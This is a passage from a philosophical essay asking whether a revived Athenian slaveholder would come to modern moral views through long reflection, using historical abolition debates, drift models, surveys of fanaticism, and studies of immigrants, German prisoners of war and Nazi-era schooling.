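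To close this gap, Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that nobody fully understands another person's suffering without forming an equally strong wish not to suffer that way in that person's place. On this view, complete knowledge of the harm would raise concern to 1 in the slaveholder's sum, and every slaveholder would then score 2 − 9 = −7, whatever he had started with. Many philosophers thought Hare moved too quickly from understanding to concern. A skilled torturer may understand very well how much his victim is suffering and use that understanding to torture him.

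A person who accepts the demand for consistency can satisfy it by extending less concern instead of more. Suppose the Athenian's concern is 0.5 for captured Greeks and 0.1 for Thracians, and he can't defend the difference. He can raise the lower number to 0.5 and so condemn both kinds of slavery, or lower the higher one to 0.1 and so approve of both. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh did something like this in the 1850s. Faced with the question of why only Black people should be slaves, he argued that slavery would also be good for white workers.

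Few slaveholders followed Fitzhugh. People are usually much surer that nobody should enslave their own children than that it is right to enslave strangers, so if they must give up one of these judgments, they have more reason to give up the one about strangers. But it is easiest to keep both and find a new difference between the two cases. A patient teacher could challenge each difference in turn, and the Athenian would at some point have to decide whether he was still giving reasons or only looking for excuses.

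### A wish that outlives its reason

The medieval bishop has three reasons for thinking the authorities should punish heretics: God commands it, heretics lead other souls to hell, and the wicked deserve to suffer. If he studied history and science for decades and lost his faith, he would have to drop the first two reasons, but he could keep the third.

Habryka suggested in a post that people would stop wanting others to burn in hell once they knew enough about the world. A commenter replied that hell may have become part of a believer's picture of a just world, something he wants for its own sake. In that case, he would still want it after losing his belief in God. Another commenter thought a believer with enough power might not need God, since he could judge the dead himself.

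Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice. A bishop who had looked forward to this all his life might miss that prospect, as the Athenian might miss being a master.

He could still accept religious toleration. If he no longer believes the doctrine that heretics deny, he has no reason to consider them wicked. He might then welcome dissenters as neighbours but still wish eternal torment on murderers. The test list does not mention hell, so he would pass the item on toleration while keeping a value that would horrify many modern people.

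Althaus and colleagues describe a further difficulty with committed believers. Many idealisation procedures aim to show what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were, and some believers wish to be more obedient and less open to doubt. A bishop of this kind might regard losing his faith as damage, in which case he would reject the result of his education in advance, however carefully he was taught. The Athenian is less likely to react this way because Greek religion had no creed or holy book for him to defend, although his fellow citizens still put Socrates to death for impiety.

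### How common such people are

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also reports a survey about hell. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria.

Researchers asked participants whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also asked how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserved to feel it forever. The researchers counted only people who agreed with creating hell, chose "forever" and gave a share of at least 1 percent. That group made up 11 to 14 percent of the samples from the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent of those from China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

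Most of the Chinese and British participants were atheists or agnostics, which suggests that many people can want a hell without believing in one. People who wanted hell also tended to score higher on a test of sadism, but the correlation was modest, at 0.25. Most of them may have been thinking about justice and taken no particular pleasure in pain.

The survey is weak evidence about what anyone would want on reflection. The samples came from the internet and did not represent their countries, almost two-thirds of the participants dropped out of the analysis, and many people gave contradictory answers. Someone who ticks "forever" in a few seconds has not considered what it means. But the results do count against the idea that almost nobody starts out with such wishes.

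The same essay estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or roughly 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. It defines fanatics by absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any violence. The estimate, however, relies mostly on surveys about support for religious or political violence. Critics replied that many people who express such support would soften if they lived among different people, and the essay itself says that many fanatics can reform. It also describes a hypothetical Nazi who hates Jews but could change his mind because he weighs evidence honestly. For a revived person, certainty would matter more than hatred because it would keep him from listening.

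### The dispute over dictators

In 2025 and 2026, writers on AI argued about what people with bad values would want after long reflection. They were mostly worried about who might control very powerful AI, but several of their arguments also apply to a slaveholder.

A writer who posts as TsviBT conjectured in 2025 that people's good motives build up over long periods more than their bad ones do. TsviBT argued that nearly everyone wants to share thoughts with others, understand them and work alongside them. A person who dominates everybody will not find this, because it requires someone who is truly separate and can disagree. People also influence those they talk to, who influence others in turn, gradually tying everyone together. TsviBT added that learning about someone increases our capacity to love them more than our capacity to hate them, with the serious exception that detailed knowledge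 of a person also makes it possible to hurt them much more. TsviBT was unsure whether Genghis Khan, after a thousand years of ruling the world, would still want only subdued minds around him.

Hegel made a related point in 1807 when he described a master who wants recognition from his slave and finds it worth little because he does not respect the slave. But the Athenian could debate fellow citizens in the assembly and still give orders to his slaves at home. Debate was unusually common in Athens, yet slavery lasted there for centuries. A man who needs some equals does not have to treat everyone as an equal, so the conjecture depends heavily on the wish for company continuing to spread.

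Habryka's April 2026 post made a case that did not depend on convergence. He argued that being a dictator or a swindler does not make someone's reflective values worse than those of a random animal or a current AI system left to itself. In his view, much of what dictators do comes from the need to stay in power. They pay off allies and crush rivals because anyone in their position who didn't would soon lose power. Without that pressure, he argued, they would still have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. He also thought that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are.

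Slaveholders were under pressure too. Cassius told the Roman senate that masters could be safe among their slaves only if the slaves feared them. A revived Roman would have no slaves to fear, and so one less motive for cruelty. But Habryka set a low standard by comparing a dictator's ideal future with an empty universe or one run by inhuman values. A future could be much better than those and still have slaves in it.

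Several readers objected that some people enjoy having power over others for its own sake. One suggested asking whether a person would still want something if it stopped feeling good. Most people would give up watching films if they no longer enjoyed them, but parents look after their children even when it is miserable. If the Athenian's love of giving orders is like a taste for films, he might lose it without regret. Habryka was wary of taking this reasoning too far, because it can make every wish look like a wish for pleasant feelings.

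The May reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, argues that the result may depend on whether knowledge or self-control comes first. In its example, if Hitler first learns economics, sociology and psychology, he may discover that Jews did not cause the problems he blamed on them, and may no longer have a reason to hate them. If he first gains the power to edit his own mind, he may make his hatred permanent before he learns anything that would weaken it. One critic answered that this would make no sense, because he would be turning a means into an end and working against what he really wanted. That is a good answer if he hated Jews only because of his false beliefs about them. But if he also enjoyed feeling superior, as the author suggested in the discussion, he might still enjoy it after his beliefs were corrected.

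The author guessed that between 5 and 50 percent of people would still value others' suffering after reflecting. One reader thought that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are not under threat. Another thought fewer than 5 percent would want suffering on a large scale. None of them had data on what people want after reflection, and their figures partly measure different things, since someone can want revenge on one enemy without wanting many people to suffer.

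Carlsmith doubts that people's values would converge, but he thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that cared about something worthless. He adds that people have mostly avoided finding out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. Laws, rivals and elections limit people's power, so they can live together without having the same values.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suspects that humans evolved to act altruistically while it helps them and to stop once they are powerful enough. He asks why people say that power corrupts rather than that it reveals character. Mao Zedong seemed sincerely idealistic to many people when he was young, and then abused his power on an enormous scale. Others replied that if nearly everyone were like this, it would be hard to explain why people in stable societies treat one another as well as they do.

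If Dai is right, the revived Athenian's good behaviour would prove little, because he depends on his hosts for everything. But he once held nearly unchecked power over five slaves. He could beat them with little fear of the law, and Athenian courts would normally hear a slave's evidence only if it had been obtained by torture. Some masters made full use of this power, while others freed slaves or buried them with affectionate epitaphs. His teachers would learn more about his concern for the two Thracians from how he treated them in private than from anything he said as a guest.

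## Whether modern views are where reflection leads

No surviving source records an Athenian of 400 BC calling for an end to slavery everywhere, and today almost everyone in Athens thinks slavery is wrong. That change doesn't establish that a revived Athenian would come to the same view, though he might do so within fifty years, even though the original change took twenty-four centuries.

### A society is not one person thinking

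In an online discussion of whether the Romans should have made their values permanent, one reader argued that Roman values would not have survived reflection. Another replied that Rome's later change of values does not show this, because historical change is very unlike one person's reflection. When one country conquers another, the losers' descendants may hold the winners' values a hundred years later, but we can't infer from this what the losers themselves would have concluded if they had learned more.

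Athens reached its present views by a route of this kind. After the Athenian fell asleep, Macedonian kings, Roman emperors and Ottoman sultans ruled the city, and its people gave up worshipping Athena and became Christians. Then, in 1823, Greek revolutionaries wrote into their constitution that any slave who set foot on Greek soil was free.

Pressure can change what people sincerely believe, even without military force. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will agree about what is good. The Mormon Church defended polygamy for decades while the United States government tried to stamp it out. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new polygamous marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval is sincere, but it is weak evidence of what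 a Mormon in 1850 would have thought after careful study.

A society can even reverse its opinion without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten people run a town. Seven have money in plantations and favour slavery, and three own mills and oppose it. A generation later the mills have prospered and seven of the ten people in charge are mill owners, so the town now opposes slavery although no one was persuaded by an argument.

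History is still some evidence, because people argued about slavery and some of them changed their minds. To apply it to the Athenian, we need to know how much of the change came from arguments and experiences that he could have too.

### Why drift looks like progress

Moral drift is change in a society's values that isn't a response to any reason to think the new values are better. A society that had only drifted would still seem to its members to have improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people get their values from whatever process produced their society, so it is trivially true that past values have moved towards present ones.

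A small model makes this exact. Put a society's view on some question at a point on a line. Each generation moves the view by a random step that averages zero and has a variance of 1, and no step depends on the ones before it. The gap between our view, *x*₀, and the view *n* generations ago, *x*₋ₙ, is then the sum of *n* steps. The variances of independent steps add up, so the expected squared gap is:

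E[(*x*₀ − *x*₋ₙ)²] = *n*

| Generations ago | Approximate date | Expected squared gap | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 BC | 80 | 8.9 |
| 40 | AD 800 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1700 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | our parents | 1 | 1 |

On average, each generation's moral views were closer to ours than the previous generation's. A monk in AD 800 who made the same comparison would find a similar trend towards his own views. An Athenian in 400 BC who could see later generations would find their views moving further from his, and he might reasonably call that decline.

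*Value evolution*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, claiming that nobody could ever have evidence of moral improvement, because a society that thought other values were better would already have adopted them. One reader replied that most people in history believed values were decaying, citing the Greek myth of a golden age followed by worse ones. Another thought the Greeks may have meant only that their ancestors lived up to the same standards better.

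The model shows that modern values need not be better just because the past looks worse. But drift and a steady push in one direction would produce different patterns. If every step also included a constant push of size *m*, the expected squared gap would be *n* + *m*²*n*². With a push of 0.5, the gap after 80 generations would be 80 + 1,600 = 1,680, compared with 80 from drift alone. Two societies that started with the same view and then drifted independently should also disagree more over time, with an expected squared gap of 2*n* after *n* generations. In the last few centuries, however, societies have come to agree more about slavery, torture and votes for women.

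### Agreement across the world

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer uses the growing agreement on liberal values to argue for moral realism. He uses "liberal values" to mean the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. He gives three reasons why the spread of these values does not look like a random walk. Changes on many separate issues fit a single coherent outlook, they have moved in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. Europe's murder rate, for example, fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are.

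Huemer's explanation is that liberal values are correct and people are slowly discovering this. In his account, some people in each generation are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's moral errors. They rarely reach the whole truth, because small departures from one's culture are much easier than large ones. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but did not extend that tolerance to atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so society shifts, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

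Even if this is right, it is weak evidence of what an ordinary Athenian would come to believe. Huemer's argument requires only a few clear-sighted people at a time, and he accepts that genes and culture might almost entirely determine what nearly everyone else believes. The Athenian could easily be one of the others. Revival would remove the obstacle that held Locke back, since the Athenian could reject slavery without moving far from the views of the society around him. But if he condemned slavery in modern London, he may only be agreeing with the people around him, as he did when he owned slaves.

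The coherence of the changes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single cause could easily move views on several issues together. If views on ten issues each moved in one of two directions at random, the chance of all ten moving the same way would be only 1 in 512, but that calculation assumes the issues are independent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three such causes. Liberal views may have spread in a single wave, and different views might have spread instead if, for instance, China had industrialised first. Industrial economies may reward societies that treat people more equally. Or countries that trade with one another may have reasons to conform. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas proposes self-interest, because many people benefit from liberal rules, and adds that people feel empathy more easily in safer and richer societies. He thinks neither process tracks moral truth.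 Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that this attempt to debunk moral progress has a gap.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a theory of this kind about moral inclusion. They think humans evolved a flexible moral psychology. People who face disease, scarcity and attacks by outsiders tend to limit their moral concern to their own group, while people whose lives are secure can extend it to strangers. Security does not guarantee this wider concern, and a politician can reverse it by persuading people that outsiders are dangerous. Huemer had considered a simpler version of this idea and objected that aristocrats were rich and safe but very illiberal. Buchanan and Powell can answer that inclusion also needs institutions and arguments that the aristocrats did not have.

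The Athenian was about ten when a plague killed perhaps a quarter of the people in his city, and he spent most of his life at war. If Buchanan and Powell are right, his indifference to Thracians may be partly a response to danger. Decades of safety might soften it, though perhaps not if the response becomes fixed in childhood.

### Who benefited from abolition

Slavery is the best-studied case on the test list. The post *Value evolution* claims that in any moral advance, people adopted the new value once doing so benefited those in power. In its account, slavery ended in the northern United States because the growing season was short, which made hiring workers cheaper than keeping slaves all year, and new machines were about to make slavery unprofitable in the South as well.

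Readers of the post disputed this history. Factories can use workers all year, so industry should have made slavery more attractive to the North. Machines did not replace most cotton pickers until the mid-twentieth century. Most tropical colonies in the Americas, where crops grow all year, had abolished slavery before the United States did in 1865.

The historian Eric Williams made a more serious economic argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) explains that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The claim about free-market ideas has held up better. Abolition was also expensive.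 *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) notes that Britain paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending. Suppressing the slave trade cost Britain almost 2 percent of its annual national income from 1807 to 1867.

Abolition could still have depended on who had something to lose. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. They compared parishes as industry grew, using coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where it would grow. Industrialising parishes sent more of these petitions and were also more likely to petition for parliamentary reform and the rights of religious minorities, so one economic change did increase petitioning on several issues at once.

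The researchers then looked at how members of Parliament voted on abolition in 1833. Manufacturers were the most opposed to slavery, and only one of them had links to plantations. But self-interest did not fully explain the votes. Merchants were fairly neutral and nobles leaned against abolition, even though about 30 percent of members with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 7 percent of those with noble titles. In their speeches on all subjects, manufacturers talked more about harm and fairness, and nobles talked less about them. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and whose values already favoured it.

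This resembles the example of the town where the prevailing opinion changed although no individual changed their mind. Like the manufacturers, the Athenian has little to lose, because his slaves are gone. But he might turn out more like a nobleman who owned no plantations and defended slavery anyway because he believed in a world of ranks.

### Whether it had to happen

Huemer's argument is strongest if many societies rejected slavery independently. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of British abolition, says in the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change* that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. After 1815, Britain used diplomatic and naval pressure to make other powers give up the slave trade. If Brown is right, the worldwide agreement against slavery is closer to one piece of evidence than to two hundred independent ones.

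Haiti is an obvious exception. Its slaves rose in 1791 and won their freedom before Britain had abolished either the slave trade or slavery. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill's history of abolition for leaving out Toussaint Louverture, who led that revolution, and for emphasising morally inspired individuals over war, revolution and payments to slave owners. Haiti makes the history of abolition less centred on Britain, but it is not an example of a slaveholding society that gave up slavery after reflection. In a later discussion with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Brown said he knew of no society of slaveholders or slave traders that had simply decided it had had enough.

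The British campaign itself might never have started. Brown argues that the American Revolution made slavery a political issue because each side blamed the other for it. Before that, not discussing it had suited everyone in the empire except the enslaved. Without the Revolution, he thinks, abolition would not have become political in the same way. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the chance circumstances of the time, while MacAskill stresses the activists' choices. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes were "very unlikely", but in the other interview he said only that they were not inevitable.

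MacAskill concludes that legal slavery could have lasted to the present day. He points out that societies can live with an inconsistency for a long time, and that forced labour has come back more than once. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. During the Second World War, Germany used about eleven million forced labourers.

However, a law can depend on luck even if the moral judgement behind it does not. Brown found many eighteenth-century Britons who were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing. He thinks it takes no great moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that people in most ages saw this but accepted slavery as the way the world worked. He compares them to people today who believe that eating meat is cruel but eat it anyway. Groups that could turn this common discomfort into a campaign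 were rare in the 1780s.

This is encouraging for the thought experiment, because the Athenian only has to judge slavery wrong, as many people did long before anyone acted on that judgement. He does not have to start a movement or defeat the sugar lobby. But the judgement was often narrow. According to Brown, none of the abolitionists thought freed slaves should be fully equal and able to do whatever they wanted, and nearly everyone on the European side believed in some form of racial inferiority. If fifty years of study made the Athenian into a typical London abolitionist of 1787, he would probably still fail the item about women.

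### What the slaves added

Brown also says that the abolitionists never really asked enslaved people what they wanted. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks such omissions explain why powerful people's moral reasoning so often goes wrong. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) describes her view that moral inquiry should work more like science, with "experiments in living" and techniques for removing bias.

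In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson treats emancipation as a set of such experiments. People in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour meant. Many former owners assumed that freed people would keep working on the plantations, now for wages. In Jamaica, many freed people instead left the estates to farm their own plots and build their own villages. Anderson argues that by contesting the terms of their work in such ways, freed people shaped how everyone understood freedom. A kind planter reflecting alone would probably have concluded only that workers should get better wages.

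Her example of John Newton is also evidence against the idea that private reflection leads people to modern views. Newton captained slave ships, later became a clergyman, and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he was in it. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He published his attack on the trade in 1788, thirty-four years after he left the sea, although he may have had doubts earlier.

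Critics object that Anderson draws general lessons about moral inquiry from very few cases, and other countries ended slavery in different ways. Moral views can also change without protest from the victims. People stopped defending the practice of leaving newborns outdoors, even though newborns could not object to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that other wrongs may go unnoticed because the victims cannot protest. For example, people kill some 200 million chickens a day, and if chickens can suffer, they cannot campaign against their treatment.

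History is a poor stand-in for one man's reflection, but Anderson's argument gives it more weight because it included people the Athenian would have left out. If he thought by himself for fifty years and still approved of slavery, while a process that included the slaves led to its rejection, his conclusion might be less trustworthy.

### Somewhere neither of them stands

Reflection might lead to views that neither the Athenian nor we hold now. A commenter on the 2010 post about Archimedes pointed out that Archimedes and a modern American could reach the same views on reflection without the American being further along. If Archimedes starts at 0 on a line, the American starts at 10, and both would end at 4, they converge completely, but Archimedes starts closer to the answer. Much of the change from his views to the American's would then have led away from the answer.

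The answer may depend on the moral question. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, distinguishes moral changes by who benefits. When society stops treating some people badly, he sees a direction that people in most ages could recognise. He thinks almost everyone in history would have agreed that a slave was better off free, if society lost nothing by it. He sees no such direction in other changes. People now see less of their cousins, defer to courts and officials instead of defending their own honour, and strike different balances between pride and humility or honesty and tact. Armstrong uses "degenerated" for values that have moved away from ours. He expects our descendants' values to degenerate in this sense on such questions, as ours have from our ancestors' point of view.

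One reader replied that freeing a slave is always a loss to the master. Another pointed out that some people valued the hierarchy itself. In 1860, Mississippi sent William Harris to urge Georgia to leave the Union. He declared that Mississippi would rather see its white people burned to the last child than live as equals with Black people. Armstrong's "no cost" condition leaves out the large loss that equality itself would be to a man like Harris.

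The revived person is in a good position to say where the modern world took a wrong turn, since he has seen both sides of it. Some of his complaints will rest on facts that his teachers can correct. Others will appeal to things that modern people already care about. The Athenian would probably ask:

- why a country calls itself a democracy when its citizens vote every few years for someone else to decide things, though in his city any citizen could speak in the assembly and a lottery filled most offices;
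- why so many old people live among strangers while their children are alive and well;
- why the United States, having abolished slavery, wrote an exception for convicts into the same amendment and still makes some of them work for a dollar an hour or less.

A Londoner cannot dismiss the Athenian's questions as ancient prejudice. She could argue that assemblies would not work for sixty million people, or that many old people like their independence, and he might come to agree. Or he might partly persuade her. In 406 BC Athens executed six generals after they failed to rescue shipwrecked sailors and, on one account, to recover the bodies of the dead. She would think the penalty monstrous, but he might convince her that her own society forgets its dead too quickly.

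In *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell allow for mistakes of this sort. They count ceasing to condemn harmless things as one kind of moral progress, but warn that dropping a rule can turn out not to be progress once its long-term effects appear. They suggest that a rule against unmarried women having children might just possibly have been worth keeping in an unjust society that gave poor mothers no support. Someone who remembers life under the old rule could notice such effects sooner than people who grew up without it.

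### If reflection wanders

Revived people and modern people might also both keep changing their views as they reflect, and never agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people agree now partly because they have done so little moral reflection. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

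Suppose reflection is also a random walk, as in the drift model, with each person taking *k* independent steps of variance 1. Two Londoners who start with the same view then have an expected squared gap of 2*k* afterwards. The Athenian and a Londoner start with a squared gap of 80, so theirs becomes 80 + 2*k*. After ten steps, the expected squared gaps are 20 and 100. After a thousand, they are 2,000 and 2,080. If long reflection wandered like this, the Athenian would end up hardly further from the Londoner than another Londoner would, and his birth in 440 BC would explain little of the gap.

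MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think reflection is entirely random, but they doubt it would lead everyone to the same moral views, whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people would not care about them after learning them, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their values and how far they are willing to move from their original views. The Athenian and the Londoner could decide differently without either being mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people would simply defer to a wiser version of themselves. They compare persuading people to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

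This matters more for the best possible future than for the test list, as with the train lines around San Francisco Bay. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people who never agree can often trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can recycle in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved. The Athenian could make bargains like this about festivals, funerals or the care of his parents' graves, but not about owning a slave, because the slave would have the most at stake and would not be a party to the deal.

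### Judging across the centuries

Bernard Williams thought that some moral disagreements are too remote for either side to judge the other. In "The Truth in Relativism" (1975) and *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he distinguished *real* from *notional* confrontations between ways of life. A confrontation is real if each way of life is a real option for the people considering it, meaning that they could adopt and live by it in their actual circumstances and keep their grip on reality without massive self-deception. Otherwise it is notional. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, however much they admire one, because the societies that made such lives possible no longer exist.

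Williams called his view the *relativism of distance*. He thought that when a confrontation between two ways of life is only notional, there is little point in calling the other one right or wrong, because no one has to choose between them. He made a partial exception for justice, since people in some past societies already argued about whether their arrangements were just. Miranda Fricker argued in 2010 that distance should make us withhold blame but need not stop us from calling a practice wrong.

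Revived people and their modern neighbours would have to respond to each other's moral views. A Londoner who reads about Athenian slavery can treat it as a fact about a society that no longer exists. If a revived Athenian moves in next door and asks where he can buy a slave to cook for him, she has to answer. He has to respond to her too, because he now lives under her laws and wants her company.

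But the confrontation is lopsided. Williams noticed that modern life had become a real option for many people in traditional societies, while their way of life was not a real option for modern people. Similarly, the Athenian can become a Londoner but can't return to his life of 400 BC, because the assembly, the household gods and the men whose respect he wanted are gone. If he comes to prefer modern morals, he will have done so when only modern life was open to him.

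## Evidence from people who moved between moral worlds

Many adults have had to live under new moral rules or have been exposed to different moral views. Some emigrated, some spent years in prison camps where their captors tried to change their politics, and others were presented with a different view in a classroom or at their front door. They are imperfect stand-ins for a revived Athenian, because they all grew up in modern times and most had at least heard of these views before. But their experiences show roughly how much ordinary people's views change and whether the changes last.

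### Immigrants and their children

The Athenian's position is something like that of an adult who moves from a country where few people accept women's equal standing to one where most do. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart's *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (2012) used international surveys to compare opinion on gender equality, sexual morality, religion and democracy in twenty mainly Muslim countries, in twenty-two Western countries, and among Muslims living in the West. On average, Muslims living in the West held views roughly midway between those of the other two groups.

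An average like this can arise in different ways. Suppose support for women's equality is 30 out of 100 in the old country and 80 in the new one, and the immigrants average 55. Each of them may have moved halfway, or half may have changed completely and the rest not at all. Some may also have disagreed with their neighbours before they left, and emigrated partly for that reason. The Athenian did not choose to come, so he might change his views less than they did. But he might also change more, because he would have nobody from Athens to agree with him, while immigrants can live among people from home and telephone their parents.

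In *Are They Acculturating?* (2014), Antje Röder and Peter Mühlau used the European Social Survey to study how immigrants' views on gender equality varied with time in their new country. Immigrants from countries with very unequal gender relations supported equality less than the native population did. The country of origin had less influence on those who had lived longer in the new one, and immigrants' children were closer still to the views around them. Röder later found a broadly similar pattern in immigrants' attitudes to homosexuality, although religion limited the change for some.

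Age at arrival also seems to matter. Léa Pessin and Bruno Arpino's *Navigating between two cultures* (2018) examined what immigrants in Europe thought about women working. The views of people who had arrived as children, or were born in the new country, were more closely related to its norms than the views of people who had moved as adults. Parents' origins can still influence children who never lived in the old country. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli's *Culture* (2009) studied American-born women whose fathers had come from abroad. In 1970, these women worked more if women in their father's country had commonly worked in 1950.

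On this evidence, the Athenian's opinion of women's standing would probably shift noticeably over fifty years, though less than his daughter's. That is more hopeful than the American panel surveys, in which views on gender had mostly settled by eighteen. But immigrants' views may change because they get used to their neighbours, without much study or argument. There is also no comparable evidence about slavery, because nobody can now emigrate from a country where it is legal. The last country to abolish it was Mauritania, in 1981.

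### German prisoners in America

During the Second World War the United States held about 370,000 German prisoners. In late 1944 the army secretly began a programme to win them over to democracy, which it called "intellectual diversion". Officers removed pro-Nazi books from camp libraries, chose the films, replaced Nazi teachers and had anti-Nazi prisoners write a newspaper, *Der Ruf*, for all the camps. After Germany surrendered, selected prisoners also took a short course at Fort Eustis in Virginia, with lectures on the American constitution and long open discussions. The commandant surprised them in his opening speech by admitting that American democracy was not perfect. According to HistoryNet, a history website, 23,147 prisoners graduated from the course.

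The War Department polled 22,153 prisoners as they left. It reported that about 74 percent had come to appreciate the value of democracy, and 33 percent described themselves as anti-Nazi and pro-democratic. Ten percent were still militant Nazis. *WAR PRISONERS*, a newspaper report from July 1946, adds that an estimated 13 percent had been anti-Nazi and pro-democratic before the programme began.

The army had no comparison group of prisoners who were not re-educated, so the rise from 13 to 33 percent may have had other causes. The men were answering their captors' questions on the way home, and most could guess which answers their captors preferred. Germany had also lost the war. HistoryNet quotes Robert Kunzig, an officer in the programme who travelled back with the first Fort Eustis graduates and watched them crowd to the train doors to see their ruined country. He thought that physical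 destruction, rather than any "new enlightenment", had removed the conditions that sustained Nazism.

Changes in the camp newspapers are just as hard to interpret. The historian Judith Gansberg reports that 33 of them were clearly Nazi at first and 3 were anti-Nazi. Later, 24 were democratic, 18 were anti-Nazi and only 1 was openly Nazi. Over the same period, anti-Nazi prisoners were taking control of the camps from the Nazis, who had threatened men for reading *Der Ruf*. Some writers may have changed their minds, while others had held the new views all along and could now print them safely.

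Older prisoners in the War Department's poll were more pro-democratic than younger ones, contrary to the usual idea of stubborn old people, and men aged 26 to 30 gave the most unfavourable answers. *Die Brücke ist geschlagen* (Steinbach 1997), a study of surveys of the prisoners, also links changes in their views to age, education and how near the end of the war was. A man of 28 in 1946 had been about 15 when Hitler took power. Older men remembered the republic before that, so some of them may have been returning to opinions they once held. The Athenian, although he is forty, resembles the younger prisoners in this respect, because he has no earlier disapproval of slavery to return to.

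Opinion in Germany itself changed less than the prisoners' poll might suggest. American occupation authorities repeatedly surveyed people in their zone after the war. In 1947 an average of 52 percent agreed that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out, five percentage points more than in 1946, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*. The same archive's *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* shows that the view was especially common among younger Germans who had grown up politically under Hitler.

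By then these people had lost the war and could read about Nazi crimes in the newspapers. About half of them still supported the idea and blamed the way their leaders had carried it out, though the question was vague enough that some may have been thinking of jobs and national pride rather than murder. A Roman who learned how cruel and wasteful slavery had been could likewise conclude that Rome should have managed it better.

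### What schools left behind

People who went to school under Hitler provide evidence over a longer period. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses national surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Seven questions asked what people thought about Jews. Three of these were asked only about Jews, including whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution. The paper counts someone as a committed anti-Semite if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to all three.

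About 4 percent of all respondents met this standard, but about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s did. After allowing for education, sex and several other differences, people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, among whom the figure was 3.6 percent. The youngest of them were six when the war ended. Men born in the 1920s were an exception, as they did not include an unusual share of extremists. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because the most fanatical had volunteered for SS units that suffered very heavy losses.

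Someone born in 1935 was ten when the Nazi regime fell and was surveyed 51 or 61 years later, after living mostly in countries that condemned what the Nazis had taught. The Athenian gets about the same amount of time. If the figures are right, half a century of a different public morality had not removed the effect of a few years of childhood teaching. But about nine in ten of these people were not committed anti-Semites by this measure. Most of them also had not spent those decades examining their views with patient teachers.

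The comparison has a weakness, because children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and sometimes the loss of their homes, which may have affected them too. Local evidence helps the case for schooling. Voigtländer and Voth found that growing up under the Nazis increased anti-Semitism most in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. They found much weaker evidence that differences in exposure to radio and cinema mattered, and concluded that schooling was probably the most effective part of the indoctrination. Their earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), found signs that parents had passed anti-Semitic attitudes to their children.

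Nazi teachers were therefore most persuasive where they taught children what their neighbours already believed. The Athenian's teachers would usually contradict what he learned at home. They might persuade him more easily by starting with something he already accepts, such as the view that enslaving fellow Greeks is shameful.

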